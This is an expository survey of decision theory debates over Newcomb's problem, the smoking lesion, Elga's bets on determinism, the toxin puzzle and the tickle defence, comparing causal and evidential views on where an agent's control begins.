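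The method is harder to apply when the agent already has evidence about what her act will lead to. Hitchcock (2016) extends Glymour and Meek's approach to such cases, including ones with crystal balls and time travellers. In Stern's example, smoking does cause cancer, but only by blackening the lungs. An oracle tells you this, and also that your lungs will turn black. You would enjoy smoking. Should you smoke?

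If control covers the act and its consequences, the answer depends on whether a consequence is still up to you once you know that it will happen. Stern reports that causal decision theorists disagree. On Howard Sobel's version, you have a reason to abstain from smoking, because cancer would be less likely if you did. On Lewis's version, you should smoke, roughly because the outcome is already settled. Lewis thought that the causal theories differ mainly in emphasis and formulation. In *Letters from Long Ago*, Rabinowicz recalls that as a young admirer of Lewis he found this attitude too conciliatory, and the case of the black lungs supports him. Stern proposes a new way of updating on such evidence, which he argues requires giving up the usual idea of a choice as an intervention.

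### Hand, attempt or decision

The view that control begins with the act doesn't specify where the act begins. It could begin with the movement of Susan's hand, her attempt to move it, or her decision. If she decides to smoke but finds her lighter empty when she tries to light a cigarette, she has decided and tried but has not smoked.

One argument that control begins with the decision is that people can't be certain of anything that comes after it. Spencer and Wells cite the philosopher Brian Hedden for the view that a person's options include only things she is certain she will do if she decides to. Susan can't be certain that she will smoke if she decides to, since something might stop her. Spencer and Wells conclude that her options are decisions, such as deciding to smoke and deciding to abstain.

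Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, starts from the acts that someone can perform. Schwarz says that a person can do something, in the sense that matters for decision theory, if some decision available to them would bring it about. A decision is available if some possible variation of the person's beliefs and desires would lead them to make it. A hiker at a junction, for example, can go left or right, because which way she goes depends on what she believes and wants.

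But an act can be described in many ways, and some descriptions would distort her calculation. Suppose you find a shrub with blueberries on it, but for all you know they are poisonous tutsan berries. If you listed "eat a blueberry" as an option, you would leave the risk of poison out of its expected value, since blueberries aren't poisonous. The option has to be "eat a berry from this shrub", which is neutral about what you don't know.

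A purely bodily description of an option can also mislead. In a case Schwarz discusses, you get a reward for closing your eyes unintentionally and a punishment for closing them intentionally. You sensibly decide to keep them open. If they did close, it would most likely be by accident, so "my eyes close" has a high expected value. But you can't choose to close them by accident. This is a reason to describe the option by what you decide to do rather than by how your body moves. But Schwarz is not satisfied with tryings and decisions either, and proposes that a model of a rational agent should include special propositions that stand for her options without describing them.

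In the standard cases, the causal decision theorist smokes and takes both boxes whether control begins with the decision, the attempt or the movement. This is because the cancer and the contents of the box depend on the agent's makeup, which comes before all three. Where control begins would matter if they depended on something later in the causal chain. The philosopher Peter Slezak has suggested building a predictor from brain recordings that reveal a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it. If your control begins with the recorded brain activity, something up to you causes the predictor to fill the box, so you should take one box on purely causal grounds, but if it begins with the movement of your hand, you should still take both.

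Neal reports the suggestion but finds it ridiculous to leave the chooser less than half a second between prediction and choice. He also rejects a related view from Wolfgang Spohn, who uses causal reasoning to defend taking one box. Spohn thinks you have in effect decided before the prediction, because thinking about the boxes only reveals a view you already held. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different conclusion.

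### A predictor that knows what kind of person you are

Ahmed has dismissed Newcomb's problem as science fiction that no real person will ever face. Neal answers that a predictor only has to be accurate enough for the two ways of calculating to conflict, and that ordinary statistics could achieve this. Different kinds of people probably tend to make different choices, so a predictor could examine participants, look up facts such as their age, grades and birthplace, and predict each person's choice from the category they fall into. Neal thinks practical, ethical and financial obstacles will keep anyone from running the experiment, but that nothing about it is far-fetched.

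Suppose, for example, that half of the participants are engineers and half are philosophers, and that 60% of engineers take one box while 60% of philosophers take both. The predictor puts a million dollars in the box for every engineer and nothing in it for any philosopher. Its prediction is then right for 60% of the people who take one box and 60% of those who take both. If you know only this success rate, the conditional value of taking one box is $600,000 and that of taking both is $401,000.

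Neal argues persuasively that it is rational to take both boxes in realistic cases like these. You were an engineer or a philosopher before you came in, and choosing as engineers usually do won't make you one. If you found out how the predictor works, your choice would no longer be evidence about the money, because your profession screens it off. An engineer would know that the million was there, a philosopher would know that it wasn't, and either would gain $1,000 by taking both boxes. So even someone who conditions on her act can foresee that she would take both if she learned the predictor's rule, whatever her profession.

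Few people would be much tempted to take one box in this case, although the evidential formula favours it by 199,000. This suggests that taking one box usually appeals to people because they imagine a predictor that somehow follows their reasoning, not one that looks up their profession. Neal treats nearly perfect prediction separately because he thinks it would require simulating the participant's thoughts, and in that case he recommends taking one box. His realistic cases therefore support taking two boxes when the predictor relies on facts that the chooser's reasoning can't affect and doesn't express. They don't settle whether she must also treat her own way of reasoning as fixed.

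### Betting on the laws of nature

Causal decision theorists need to say what stays the same when we suppose that someone acts differently. The past and the laws of nature seem the safest things to hold fixed. But if determinism is true, the past and the laws together settle every act, so nobody could have acted differently unless one or the other had been different. Fusco repeats an example from the philosopher Cian Dorr. Suppose that you didn't blink a moment ago. Under determinism, if you had blinked, either the past or the laws would have been different, and either possibility seems very strange.

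Ahmed turned this puzzle into a series of bets. One of them, in Elga's version, is a bet on the laws of nature. Let D be the claim that some deterministic theory, such as Newtonian mechanics, is exactly true, and suppose that you are 90% confident of D. You can bet on D by raising your hand or against it by keeping your hand down. You win one unit if you are right, and you care about nothing else. You are certain that moving your hand does not affect the laws or the distant past. It seems obvious that you should raise your hand.

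We can try to reach that verdict while holding the past constant. Let H be the claim that the world at the start of 1900 was in a state that, together with D, implies that you raise your hand now. Suppose you think that if D is true, H is as likely as not. If D and H are both true, you will raise your hand. If you had kept it down, given the same past, the laws would have had to be different, so D would have been false and you would have won by betting against it. We can fill in the rest of the table the same way, assuming that if D is in fact false, it would be false whatever you did.

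| How things are | Probability | Raise hand (bet on D) | Keep hand down (bet against D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D true, and the past leads to a raised hand | 45% | 1 | 1 |
| D true, and the past leads to a lowered hand | 45% | 0 | 0 |
| D false | 10% | 0 | 1 |

Raising your hand is worth 0.45 and keeping it down is worth 0.55. So you should bet against a theory that you are 90% sure is true, which is absurd.

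The obvious remedy is to hold the laws constant and let the past vary, which correctly makes betting on D worth 0.9 and betting against it 0.1. But Elga adds a second bet, adapted from another of Ahmed's, in which you get a million if H is true and a further thousand if you keep your hand down. This is Newcomb's problem with the year 1900 in place of the opaque box. You can't influence 1900, so whatever the world was like then, you are a thousand better off with your hand down. Yet if the past varies with your act while the laws stay the same, raising your hand comes out ahead by 0.9 × 1,000,000 − 1,000 = 899,000, and a causal decision theorist who reasons this way in effect takes one box.

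Elga proves that the difficulty is not limited to these two ways of supposing. His proof covers every theory that values an option by its expected value on the supposition that you choose it, however the theory handles suppositions. In outline:

- P(H if you raise your hand) is at least P(D if you raise your hand), because H is true whenever D is true and your hand is up.
- P(D if you raise your hand) is greater than P(D is false if you keep it down), or else raising your hand would not be the better bet on the laws.
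- P(D is false if you keep it down) is at least P(H if you keep it down), because if H is true and your hand stays down, D must be false.

H is therefore more probable supposing that you raise your hand than supposing that you don't. If the prize for H is large enough, you should then raise your hand in the second bet as well. So no theory of this kind can imply both that you should bet on D in the first case and that you should keep your hand down in the second, whatever the prizes. Evidential decision theorists can accept this, since they are willing to raise their hands both times.

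The same reasoning shows that anyone more than 50% confident of determinism has to let the past or the laws vary with her act. If supposing an act changed the probability of neither H nor D, then P(D) would be at most P(H), and P(H) would be at most the probability that D is false. D could then be no more than 50% likely.

Elga, himself a causal decision theorist, lists several ways out and finds a difficulty in each. You could say that people have some influence over which laws hold, which is easier to accept if laws are only summaries of what happens. You could let the past depend on the act and accept the odd result, because hardly anyone cares about the exact state of the world in 1900. Or you could look for a theory that doesn't involve supposing acts. James Joyce instead argues that if D is true, one of your two apparent options is impossible, though you don't know which, so you aren't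 really facing a decision. By that standard, a hiker at the junction in a deterministic world wouldn't be facing one either, whereas Schwarz's test counts both paths as things she can do.

Fusco replies that a causal decision theorist's probabilities can shift during deliberation, whereas Elga assumes that you face both bets with the same probabilities. In Fusco's example, a predictor left $10 in Hoboken if she expected you to stay there tonight, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected you to go there. At first you are 75% confident that you will stay and that she expected it, so staying is worth $7.50 and going $3.75. As you ride the bus to Secaucus, you become more confident that she foresaw the trip. Once you are sure you will go, going is worth $15 and staying nothing.

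Fusco treats the laws as a predictor of this sort. In the bet on the laws, you can become confident that you will raise your hand, and therefore that D predicted it. In the bet on 1900, you become confident that you will keep your hand down. Your probabilities when you act therefore differ between the bets, so Elga's proof doesn't rule out choosing differently in the two bets. If both bets depended on a single hand movement, combining their prizes would create a new decision problem, in which keeping your hand down would no longer be better in every case unless the sure thousand were worth more than the bet on the laws.

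This finds a gap in the argument but doesn't solve the problem in the table, where keeping your hand down is at least as good in every row and better in the last. Shifting probability between rows can't change that. To get the right answer about the laws, Fusco must avoid saying that D would have been false if you had acted differently. She declines to say whether the past or the laws would have been different, and argues that you can decide what to do without knowing. That may be true of the trip to Secaucus, where the prizes depend only on your movements and the prediction. But in the bet on the laws, what you would have won by keeping your hand down depends on whether D would still have been true.

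In the usual versions of Newcomb's problem, causal decision theorists can more easily hold the prediction constant while supposing that you choose otherwise. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, one in ten people with a given brain reading does what it didn't predict. Even in a deterministic world, you could then have chosen differently because of some small difference that the predictor never measured, with the same brain reading and the same money in the box. Elga's second bet rules out any such difference, because H concerns the whole state of the world and, together with D, determines what you do. The closer a predictor comes to measuring everything that determines your choice, the harder it is to hold its prediction constant while supposing that you choose otherwise.

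## The view that a deliberating agent must treat the choice as uncaused

Even if every choice has causes, the person making it may have to leave them out of her reasoning. A neurologist could study Susan's brain, list the causes of her smoking and perhaps predict it. But while Susan is deciding, she has to regard both smoking and abstaining as open to her, since otherwise she would have nothing to decide. Some philosophers conclude from this that control begins with the act. Their view rests on the standpoint from which people choose, so they think no discovery about brains or the laws of nature could change where control begins.

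The idea has roots in Kant, who held that we can see an action either as a natural event with causes or from the perspective of freedom. Kant applied this to everyone's actions. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?*, describes a later version that applies the perspective of freedom mainly to the choice a person is making now. In this version, she can't predict the outcome of her own deliberation while it lasts, though other people can predict what she will do.

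*Prediction and Decision* (2026) points out that a decision gives you a view of your future based on your reasons for acting, not on evidence. Suppose neuroscientists put a chip in your brain that lets them control your thoughts, and tell you that they will make you go for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict that you will go, but you haven't decided to.

### Leaving the act out of the probabilities

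Wolfgang Spohn built this standpoint into decision theory in 1976. In *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, he states the principle that a decision model contains no probabilities for the acts the person is deciding between. Susan's model may include the probability that she has the lesion, but not the probability that she will smoke.

Spohn's main reason is economy. To compare her options, Susan needs to know how good the possible outcomes are and how probable they would be under each option, but not how likely she is to choose each one. Even the evidential formula uses only the probabilities of outcomes given an act, and Spohn has never seen a decision rule that ranks acts by how probable they are.

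From this he derives a further principle, that the acts under consideration are exogenous:

- In a causal graph with probabilities, an arrow from the lesion to smoking needs numbers for how probable smoking is with the lesion and without it, such as 90% and 10%.
- Those numbers are probabilities for the act, so Susan's model can't contain them.
- No arrow in her model can therefore lead to smoking, which means that smoking has no causes there.
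- Something without causes in such a graph is evidence only about its effects, so Susan's smoking is no evidence about the lesion.

To find the probability that Susan has the lesion, smokes and gets cancer, an observer multiplies 0.5 for the lesion, 0.9 for smoking given the lesion, and 1 for cancer given the lesion, which gives 0.45. Susan leaves out the 0.9 because it concerns her own act, so her probability of having the lesion and getting cancer is 0.5 whether she smokes or not. Pearl's method for turning an observed act into an action gives the same figure. On these principles, Susan should smoke and you should take both boxes.

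Spohn says it would be silly to deny that acts have causes. In his view, they lack causes only in the model the agent uses to choose. But that model looks like the observer's model with some arrows erased, which suggests that the observer's model is true and the agent's is a convenient fiction.

Spohn replies that neither the agent's standpoint nor the observer's comes first. To explain what people do, an observer has to compare it with what would be rational, and to work that out he must think about the choice as the agent does. Even a demon who knew the position of every particle would have to learn to think this way before he could understand our talk of what someone ought to do. This is a good reason to keep the agent's standpoint, but it doesn't show that the agent should ignore what she knows from the observer's standpoint.

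### A ticket that pays if you smoke

The philosopher Isaac Levi summed up a similar view in the phrase "deliberation crowds out prediction". *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) defends a weak and a strong thesis. The weak thesis is that someone making a choice must regard each of her options as a serious possibility, so she can't be certain which one she will take. The strong thesis is that she shouldn't assign any probability to taking a particular option, not even 50%.

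Levi's argument uses bets, a common way to measure how strongly people believe things. If you would pay up to $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, your probability for rain is 45%. Suppose Susan prefers smoking to abstaining, all things considered, and you offer her a ticket that pays $100 if she smokes. She has four options, because she can combine either act with buying or refusing the ticket. At any price below $100, her best option is to buy the ticket and smoke, since she then does what she prefers and makes a profit.

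Susan should therefore pay anything up to $100. If her bets measure her beliefs, she is certain that she will smoke. But then abstaining isn't a serious possibility for her, so by the weak thesis it isn't an option. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so only acts it would be rational to choose would ever count as options, and a theory of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that Susan should have any probability for smoking.

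Spohn had used bets in a different way in 1977, and Rabinowicz reconstructs his argument. Suppose that act A is worth 10 to you and act B is worth 15. A ticket that costs 90 pays 100 if you do A. The profit of 10 raises the value of A to 20, so you should buy the ticket and do A. Another ticket costs 1 and pays 4 if you do A. It would raise the value of A only to 13, so you should refuse it and do B. You would pay 90% of the prize for one ticket but refuse to pay 25% for the other, which would make no sense if the tickets were bets on rain. Spohn concludes that only the profit from a bet on your own act matters to you, not the odds, so your bets can't reveal a probability.

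Rabinowicz objects that someone willing to buy a ticket and do A may not be willing to buy the ticket on its own. If Susan has any doubt about whether she would go on to smoke, she would be unwise to pay almost $100 for a ticket that can gain her almost nothing. Levi answers that she can't have this doubt, because buying the ticket and smoking is a single option, and it counts as an option only if she is sure she would carry it out if she chose it. A bet on its own suits only someone who is predicting her behaviour rather than controlling it.

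Levi's answer defends the argument about how Susan should bet, but it also shows a weakness in using bets to measure her beliefs. Offering someone $100 to smoke is a poor way to find out how likely she was to smoke, because it gives her a new reason to do so. It follows that she has no probability for smoking only if having a probability is nothing more than being ready to bet. Levi says that his argument depends on equating the two. He allows that a deliberating person could coherently have probabilities for her acts, but he considers them useless for working out what to do.

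### Red wine, job offers and toast

People seem to predict their own choices all the time. Spohn and Levi can accept most of these predictions, because their principle covers only the choice someone is making now. You can be confident today that you will brush your teeth tonight, and Professor Procrastinate, while deciding whether to accept the invitation, can estimate how likely he is to write the review. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) also argues against banning all use of such predictions in deliberation, though it holds that what someone would do if fully rational and strong-willed still has some authority over what she should do.

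Hájek argues in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* that we can predict a choice even while we are making it. Suppose you are choosing between job offers from two universities, and one raises its offer by $10,000. You haven't decided yet, but it is natural to think you have become more likely to go there. Or if you are choosing between red and white wine, you surely think you are more likely to order red than to order red followed by port.

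Hájek also argues that a ban on such probabilities would spread to many other beliefs. Suppose you are choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and you are sure that your wife will worry if and only if you go to Iraq. Under the ban, you can't have a probability for her worrying, because it would also give you a probability for your own choice. Or suppose you read a detailed description of someone facing a decision and think she is 70% likely to choose A. If you then discover that the person is you, on Levi's view you should no longer have a probability for that choice, although you have only gained information.

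Spohn replies that nothing prevents people from predicting a choice they are making. Once Susan judges that smoking is best, she can infer that she will smoke, but the prediction follows from her decision and adds nothing to it. This reply works less well for the job offers, since you can estimate where you are likely to go before you have judged which job is best. You might use that estimate in a separate decision about where to start looking at flats, but it would be odd to count your likelihood of accepting a job as a further reason to accept it.

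James Joyce also allows people to assign probabilities to their present choices. He treats a partly formed intention as a kind of belief about what one will do, which can grow stronger or weaker as one deliberates. But he agrees with Levi that nobody should infer that she should do something from the fact that she is likely to do it. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), Yang Liu and Huw Price argue that the apparent disagreement comes largely from different uses of words such as "intention" and "belief".

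Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, answer Hájek in more detail. ("DARC" is Hájek's acronym for the thesis he opposes.) They compare a deliberating person to a satnav that is recalculating a route. Suppose the detective Miss Marple was 75% confident that the butler did it until she found new evidence, and she is still thinking about what it means. It would be misleading to say that she is 75% confident, and she has not yet reached a new figure. Such gaps are common whenever thinking takes time, so the ones that Levi needs are not unusual. You could still say that her confidence is 75% until she revises it, but Liu and Price think that would be a choice about how to use the word "confidence".

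Liu and Price also have a deeper reason, which they take from the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks whether you believe that it is raining, you think about the weather, not about your own mind. Similarly, if someone asks what you are going to do now, you normally think about what to do. They imagine the owner of a bed and breakfast who asks a guest whether he will have toast, and whether he expects to order toast today. While the guest is still making up his mind, he can answer the second question only by deciding whether to have toast. He can then know what he will do from his decision, without studying his habits.

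This explains why Hájek's reader can't keep her 70% once she learns that the decision is hers. She now has to decide what she was only trying to predict. But it doesn't explain why she should learn nothing from her choice about what caused it. Susan can believe "If I smoke, I probably have the lesion" while she is undecided because, unlike "I will probably smoke," it doesn't predict what she will choose.

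Levi thinks she can't keep the two apart so easily. In the version with numbers, 90% of people with the lesion smoke, as do 10% of people without it, and the lesion is present in 90% of smokers and 10% of abstainers. Rabinowicz shows that four figures of this kind determine the probability of the act:

- P(smoke) = 0.9 × P(lesion) + 0.1 × (1 − P(lesion))
- P(lesion) = 0.9 × P(smoke) + 0.1 × (1 − P(smoke))

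The only solution is that both probabilities are one half. So if Susan applies all four figures to herself, she has a probability for smoking after all. Likewise, someone who applies the predictor's record to her own choice of boxes has a probability for that choice. Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem isn't a proper decision problem and therefore can't show a conflict between causal decision theory and its rivals.

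Rabinowicz's own view is less drastic. An evidential decision theorist needs only the probability of each outcome given each act, so Susan could use the figures for smokers and abstainers without any opinion about how often people with the lesion smoke. Her model would contain no probability for her act, yet smoking would still count as bad news. Spohn's graph excludes this only because it gives smoking no causes. Connecting smoking to the lesion would therefore require an arrow from smoking to the lesion, which normally means that smoking causes the lesion, and nobody believes that.

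### Causes as seen by an agent

Price would define the causal arrows in terms of the agent's probabilities. On his agency account of causation, roughly, one event causes another if a free agent could bring about the second by bringing about the first. A falling barometer is evidence of a storm, but pushing the needle down won't make a storm more likely. According to the agency account, that is what we mean when we say that barometers don't cause storms. An act's effects are whatever depends on it from the standpoint of someone choosing whether to do it.

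This has an odd consequence for Newcomb's problem. As *Realistic Newcomb Problems* summarises a 1992 paper by Price, if you believe that the contents of the boxes depend evidentially on your choice, you must also believe that they depend on it causally. You then can't accept the puzzle as stated, because it rules out causal influence. If the predictor's record is no evidence about a choice you make freely, you should take both boxes. If it is evidence about your choice, taking one box is a means of getting the million. Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, note that causal decision theorists should then take one box too.

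The same test applies to Susan. Perhaps the correlation between smoking and the lesion comes from people who smoke without deliberating, and disappears among those who deliberate as she does. In that case, abstaining isn't a way to avoid cancer, and she should smoke. If the correlation were just as strong among people who deliberated, the agency account would seem to imply that abstaining is a means of not having the lesion. This is much harder to believe than the claim that taking one box is a means of getting the million, even though the numbers are the same in both cases.

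Price and Liu draw on Dummett's defence of the idea that someone can sensibly try to affect the past. Dummett imagined a tribe whose young men travel for two days to hunt lions, hunt for two days and spend two days returning. The chief dances for all six days to make them brave, including the last two, when the hunt is over. The objection that the men have either been brave or not, so dancing now is pointless, is the same argument as in the air raid case. It doesn't refute the chief if dancing on those last two days really has gone along with bravery. His belief makes sense, however, only while he can't learn how the hunt went independently of whether he dances.

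In Newcomb's problem, you can't see what is in the box before you choose, but your friend can. From her standpoint, the money is already there or not, and your choice won't change that. Price can accept this because, on his account, what causes what depends on the standpoint from which one asks. Many causal decision theorists will reject that account and say that he is only calling evidence causation. But if causes don't depend on anyone's standpoint, these theorists need to explain why a person should follow them when the evidence about her own choices favors a different option.

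### The toxin puzzle

Spohn recommended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem for about thirty years. Critics ask two-boxers why they aren't rich, and two-boxers usually answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) says that this answer had come to sound "self-pitying" to him. He now recommends taking one box, and he argues that causal decision theorists can do so without giving up their theory.

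His argument is easiest to follow in a puzzle that Gregory Kavka published in 1983. In Spohn's version, a scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you have formed the intention to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. The reward depends only on a brain scan that checks whether you have the intention, so you don't have to drink anything to get it. But you know tonight that by noon the scan will be over and you will have no reason to drink, so it seems that you can't sincerely intend to do it.

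Spohn thinks the answer depends on when you decide. If you put off the decision until noon, it can't affect the scan, and you should leave the glass alone. If you decide before midnight, the causes run as follows:

- decision → drinking → sickness
- decision → scan → reward

You should then decide to drink, because $10,000 outweighs a few hours of sickness. At noon you walk in and drink without further thought. For Spohn, being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so if you plan to think it over at noon, you haven't yet decided.

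An obvious objection is that it would be irrational to drink the toxin at noon when a moment's thought would save you from being sick. Spohn points out that people often make plans in the evening and simply carry them out the next morning. He admits that nobody knows the correct general rule for decisions spread over time, but he thinks the toxin puzzle doesn't require one because it contains only one decision. His critic doubts that there is only one. Someone who can't help thinking again at noon will face a second decision, and if she foresees this tonight, she is like the professor who knows that his resolution won't last.

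### A decision that the predictor reads

Spohn's earlier graph for Newcomb's problem included an act but no decision. He now adds the decision as a separate variable, which stands for the whole state of mind that leads to the act, including beliefs, desires and the resulting intention. He calls models that include the agent's own decisions in this way *reflexive*.

Adding the decision doesn't by itself favour one box. Ellery Eells had already done it in 1982, with a graph in which some earlier cause X influences both the decision and the prediction:

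- X → decision → act → money
- X → prediction → money

Eells argued that you know your own state of mind when you choose. Given that knowledge, your act is no further evidence about X or the prediction, so you should take both boxes. Spohn agrees about this graph but proposes another, in which the decision itself is the common cause:

- decision → act → money
- decision → prediction → money

Suppose you act as you decide, and the predictor forecasts your decision correctly 90% of the time. Deciding to take one box is then worth 900,000, and deciding to take both is worth 101,000. Conditioning gave the same figures, but here they come from the effects of the decision. In Eells's graph, taking both boxes is still worth 1,000 more than taking one.

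Spohn also wants to recover a graph with only the act, the prediction and the money. If you delete a common cause from a graph, you normally connect its two effects with an arrow from the earlier to the later. Here that arrow would run from the prediction to the act. But acts have no causes in a decision model, so the arrow would disappear, and the causal decision theorist would go back to taking both boxes. Spohn therefore lets the arrow run from the act to the prediction. He calls it a "shadow arrow", a trace of the common cause he has left out, and says it doesn't represent backward causation. His reason is that the causal structure shouldn't depend on whether the prediction comes before or after the act.

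A two-boxer could accept that and erase the arrow in both cases, so the simplified graph can't persuade anyone who rejects the fuller one. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb’s Paradox* responds to Spohn by adding non-causal knowledge to the causal model, which keeps the connection without an arrow. Like Spohn, it concludes that the agent should take one box.

Spohn denies that he has become an evidential decision theorist, and his treatment of smoking supports his denial. The usual thought experiment, in which a gene causes the desire to smoke, matches Eells's graph, so if you have the desire, you should smoke. Spohn adds a case in which the desire causes cancer by some route other than smoking. This case matches his own graph, and he says you shouldn't smoke or even want to.

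Spohn takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the usual lesion case, because the predictor responds to the decision, whereas the lesion comes before it. But the case he adds shows how much he includes in the decision. In *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, he says that we don't choose our desires as we choose meals from a menu, though we can influence them. If a desire already gives someone cancer, telling her not to have it is closer to saying what would be good than to advising her.

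### Deciding before you have heard of the boxes

In Spohn's graph, the decision must come before the prediction, yet you may hear about the boxes only after the predictor has filled them. He answers that you may have been committed to taking one box all along, simply by being rational, and that the predictor noticed this. Spohn concedes that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account, but he compares it to your belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which you probably held for years before anyone asked.

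Neal objects that people can change their minds, and he makes it a condition of Newcomb's problem that participants are free to do so in the deliberation room. He means "free" in the ordinary sense, so their thinking may still have causes. Suppose you came in inclined to take one box, and the predictor noticed. You then work through the argument for two boxes, find it convincing, and take both. You made that decision after the prediction, so it couldn't have influenced the prediction.

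Spohn could reply that you weren't really committed to one box, and that a good predictor can tell real commitment from apparent commitment. But if the predictor foresaw that you would change your mind, it must have relied on whatever made you open to the argument. That cause was in place before your decision, as in Eells's graph.

A causal decision theorist who isn't convinced by Spohn might still take one box, because even a small chance that her present decision influenced the prediction would be reason enough. A chance that she was already committed is different, because in that case her deliberation only reveals a commitment that the predictor found earlier, much as Susan's smoking would reveal the lesion. She can count the prediction as an effect of her present decision only if she treats that earlier commitment as still up to her.

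## The view that only evidence counts

Evidential decision theorists can advise someone without settling whether an earlier commitment is still up to her. They need to know only her options, what she wants, and how probable she thinks each outcome is given each option. Ahmed, in *Evidential Decision Theory*, states their rule as "Do what you most want to learn that you will do." Someone facing the two boxes would most want to learn that she will take only one, so they recommend taking one.

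The philosopher Richard Jeffrey worked out this theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Joyce (2007) says in *Are Newcomb Problems Really Decisions?* that Jeffrey long held that decision theory should not use explicitly causal notions. In Jeffrey's theory, acts, states of the world and outcomes are all *propositions*, things that can be true or false. The value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it might be true, weighted by how probable each way is given that the proposition is true.

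Suppose you hear that your train will be late. Nine in ten late trains on this line delay you by ten minutes, which you rate at −10, and one in ten makes you miss a connection, which you rate at −200. The news is worth 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−200) = −29. Jeffrey would calculate the value of "I take one box" in the same way. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook by Schwarz, counts it in the theory's favour that an act's expected value equals its value as a proposition. Causal decision theorists have to explain why an act can be worth choosing when it would be worse news than the alternative.

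Another advantage, according to the textbook, is that evidence is easier to define than causation. Two things are probabilistically independent if learning one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Nobody has an equally clear definition of causal independence, and Bertrand Russell wanted to drop the word "cause" from philosophy.

Ahmed also thinks that only this theory takes full account of the fact that choices have causes. In his view, no inner part of a person acts on the world without being affected by it, and outside influences affect someone's decisions as much as they affect her digestion. If Susan knows that people with the lesion smoke more often, Ahmed thinks she should use that knowledge, whereas under Spohn's earlier model and Pearl's interventions she sets it aside while she chooses.

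On this view, the deliberative "should" is the evaluative "should" restricted to the agent's options. Winning the lottery would be wonderful news for Luckless Larry, but it isn't one of his options. He should take whichever option it would be best to learn that he takes. Control plays no part in this rule unless it determines what counts as an option.

### What the two-boxer wants

Someone who has decided to take both boxes should be able to say what she hopes to get by it. *Two-boxing is irrational* argues that she has no good answer. She expects the opaque box to be empty, so she expects to get $1,000. Her aim can't be to get as much money as possible, because she has believed all along that she will get $1 million if she takes one box. It can't be to get more than nothing either, because she believes that taking one box would achieve that too. She can only say that she will get more than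 she would if she took one box.

David Lewis, who favoured taking both boxes, agreed that this is how two-boxers reason. He wrote that one-boxers are convinced by "if I take one box I will be a millionaire", and two-boxers by what would have happened otherwise.

*Two-boxing is irrational* allows such a comparison to justify an act only if it leads to an aim that can be stated without the comparison. Suppose a businessman is obsessed with doing better than his rival would in his place. He can make $900,000 easily, $2 million honestly but with effort, or $3 million dishonestly, and he thinks his rival would make $1 million. His obsession gives him the plain aim of making more than $1 million. That rules out the easy deal but gives him no reason to prefer one of the other two deals over the other. The two-boxer thinks she would get nothing if she took one box, so her comparison gives her only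 the plain aim of getting more than nothing.

David Hume described a farmer who won't help his neighbour with the harvest because he is sure the neighbour won't help him in return. The farmer has a plain aim, a day of leisure, so the argument doesn't count against him.

But the farmer's case also suggests that the argument works only because both boxes contain money. Suppose we replace the $1,000 with a concert ticket that is worth as much to the two-boxer. She now has a plain aim too, to hear the concert, and she can't achieve it by taking one box. A one-boxer will say that no concert is worth a million dollars, but that assumes the two-boxer gives up a million by taking the ticket, and she thinks her choice doesn't affect whether the million is there. Susan also has a plain aim, to enjoy a cigarette. The argument is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who holds the contents of the box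 constant.

### The tickle defence

Susan's case is more awkward for evidential decision theorists, because almost everyone thinks she should smoke and their formula seems to favour abstaining. Their usual answer is the *tickle defence*, according to which their rule allows Susan to smoke once she takes account of what she can notice about herself. It goes like this:

- The lesion leads people to smoke by giving them a craving for cigarettes, and in no other way.
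- Susan can tell whether she has the craving before she decides.
- If she has it, she should conclude that she probably has the lesion. If she doesn't, she probably lacks the lesion.
- Among people with the craving, those who smoke are no more likely to have the lesion than those who resist. The same is true among people without the craving.
- Whatever Susan notices, smoking would therefore tell her nothing further about the lesion. She would enjoy it, so she should smoke.

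The craving screens off smoking from the lesion. Susan gets any bad news when she notices the craving, and abstaining after that gives her no further evidence about whether she has the lesion.

Eells extended the defence in 1982 to cases without any distinct craving. His main assumption, which Huttegger (2023) quotes in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, is that a common cause can make a rational person perform an act only by giving her beliefs and desires in light of which the act is best, and that she believes this. If she also knows her beliefs and desires, she learns nothing more about the common cause from her act. Philosophers call a proposition about the agent's own beliefs and desires a *metatickle*, and it plays the part of the craving.

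Neal finds the defence "perhaps too clever" and doubts that it is why nearly everyone thinks Susan should smoke. He suspects that people reason causally, and that evidential theorists added the defence afterwards. Even if he is right, the defence could still show that the evidential rule gives the right answer. If it does, a case in which Susan can feel the craving can't be used to choose between the two theories, because she should smoke under both.

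### Whether the defence reaches the two boxes

Eells thought it did, which is why his graph of Newcomb's problem supported taking both boxes. He assumed that whatever the predictor detected can influence a rational person's choice only through beliefs and desires she already knows she has.

Most philosophers think that the defence does not extend to Newcomb's problem, because everyone in the story has the same relevant beliefs and desires. Everyone wants more money and knows how the predictor works, so you learn nothing about the prediction by noticing that you want a million dollars. The people who take one box must therefore differ from the rest in some other way, perhaps in the decision rule they follow.

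Neal constructs a smoking case with the same feature. Everyone wants to smoke, everyone knows that a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and the lesion causes smoking by inclining people towards a decision rule that recommends it. Ahmed considers this absurd because a realistic lesion would also make people smoke if they had never heard of it. The evidential and causal rules agree for such people, so their choice of rule couldn't be what made them smoke. Neal replies that we can imagine a population in which everyone has heard of the lesion.

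Eells had a different objection, that a common cause can't affect which rule a rational person uses. Neal answers that people who try hard to be rational still make mistakes about decision theory and persist in them for decades, as the debate over Newcomb's problem shows. That is a good answer if the predictor examines ordinary people. It doesn't settle what a perfectly rational person should expect about herself, but she too would need to know that the predictor relied only on her beliefs and desires.

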